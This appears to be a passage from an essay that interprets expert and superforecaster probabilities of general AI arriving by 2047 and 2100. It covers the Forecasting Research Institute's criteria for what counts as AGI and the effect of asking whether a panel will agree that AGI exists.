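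The approximation is exact if the experts rank in the same order on both questions, because the same expert is then in the middle on both. That is probably closer to the truth than the example, since people who doubt that general AI will arrive this century presumably tend to expect it late if it does. We would need the experts' individual answers to know how close it is.

Forecasters seem to have changed their minds more about when general AI will arrive than about whether it will. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050, and 74.8% by 2100. Superforecasters' 2026 estimates imply about 40% by 2047 and 80% by 2100. The mid-century estimate has roughly doubled, but the chance that AGI won't arrive by 2100 has fallen only from about 25% to 20%. This comparison is loose because the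 questions and groups were different. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours found that all five types of forecaster it reviewed had shortened their estimates in recent years, but it didn't consider any of the forecasts especially reliable.

The experts' remaining 20% also covers more than the chance of a barrier. It includes the chance that general AI arrives after 2100, the chance of a defeater such as a war or a lasting ban, and the chance that a general AI is built but does not meet the Forecasting Research Institute's criteria. To count, an AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. It must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour. A system that matched ordinary professionals at everything, or one that its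 developer kept secret, would be a general AI but would not count.

Even a system that met them might not be enough, because the question was whether more than half of the panelists would *agree* that AGI exists. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a forum post about the same panel, notes that asking people what others will say can make them more honest, since they don't have to defend an unpopular opinion as their own. But asking this way also mixes a forecast about technology with a forecast about how a group will use a word, and experts already disagree over whether that word fits Astra.

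An expert who gives an 80% chance that the panel will declare AGI can't consistently put the barrier claim above 20%, unless they expect the panel to do so by mistake. That 20% also has to cover any chance they give to late arrival, defeaters or disputes over the definition.
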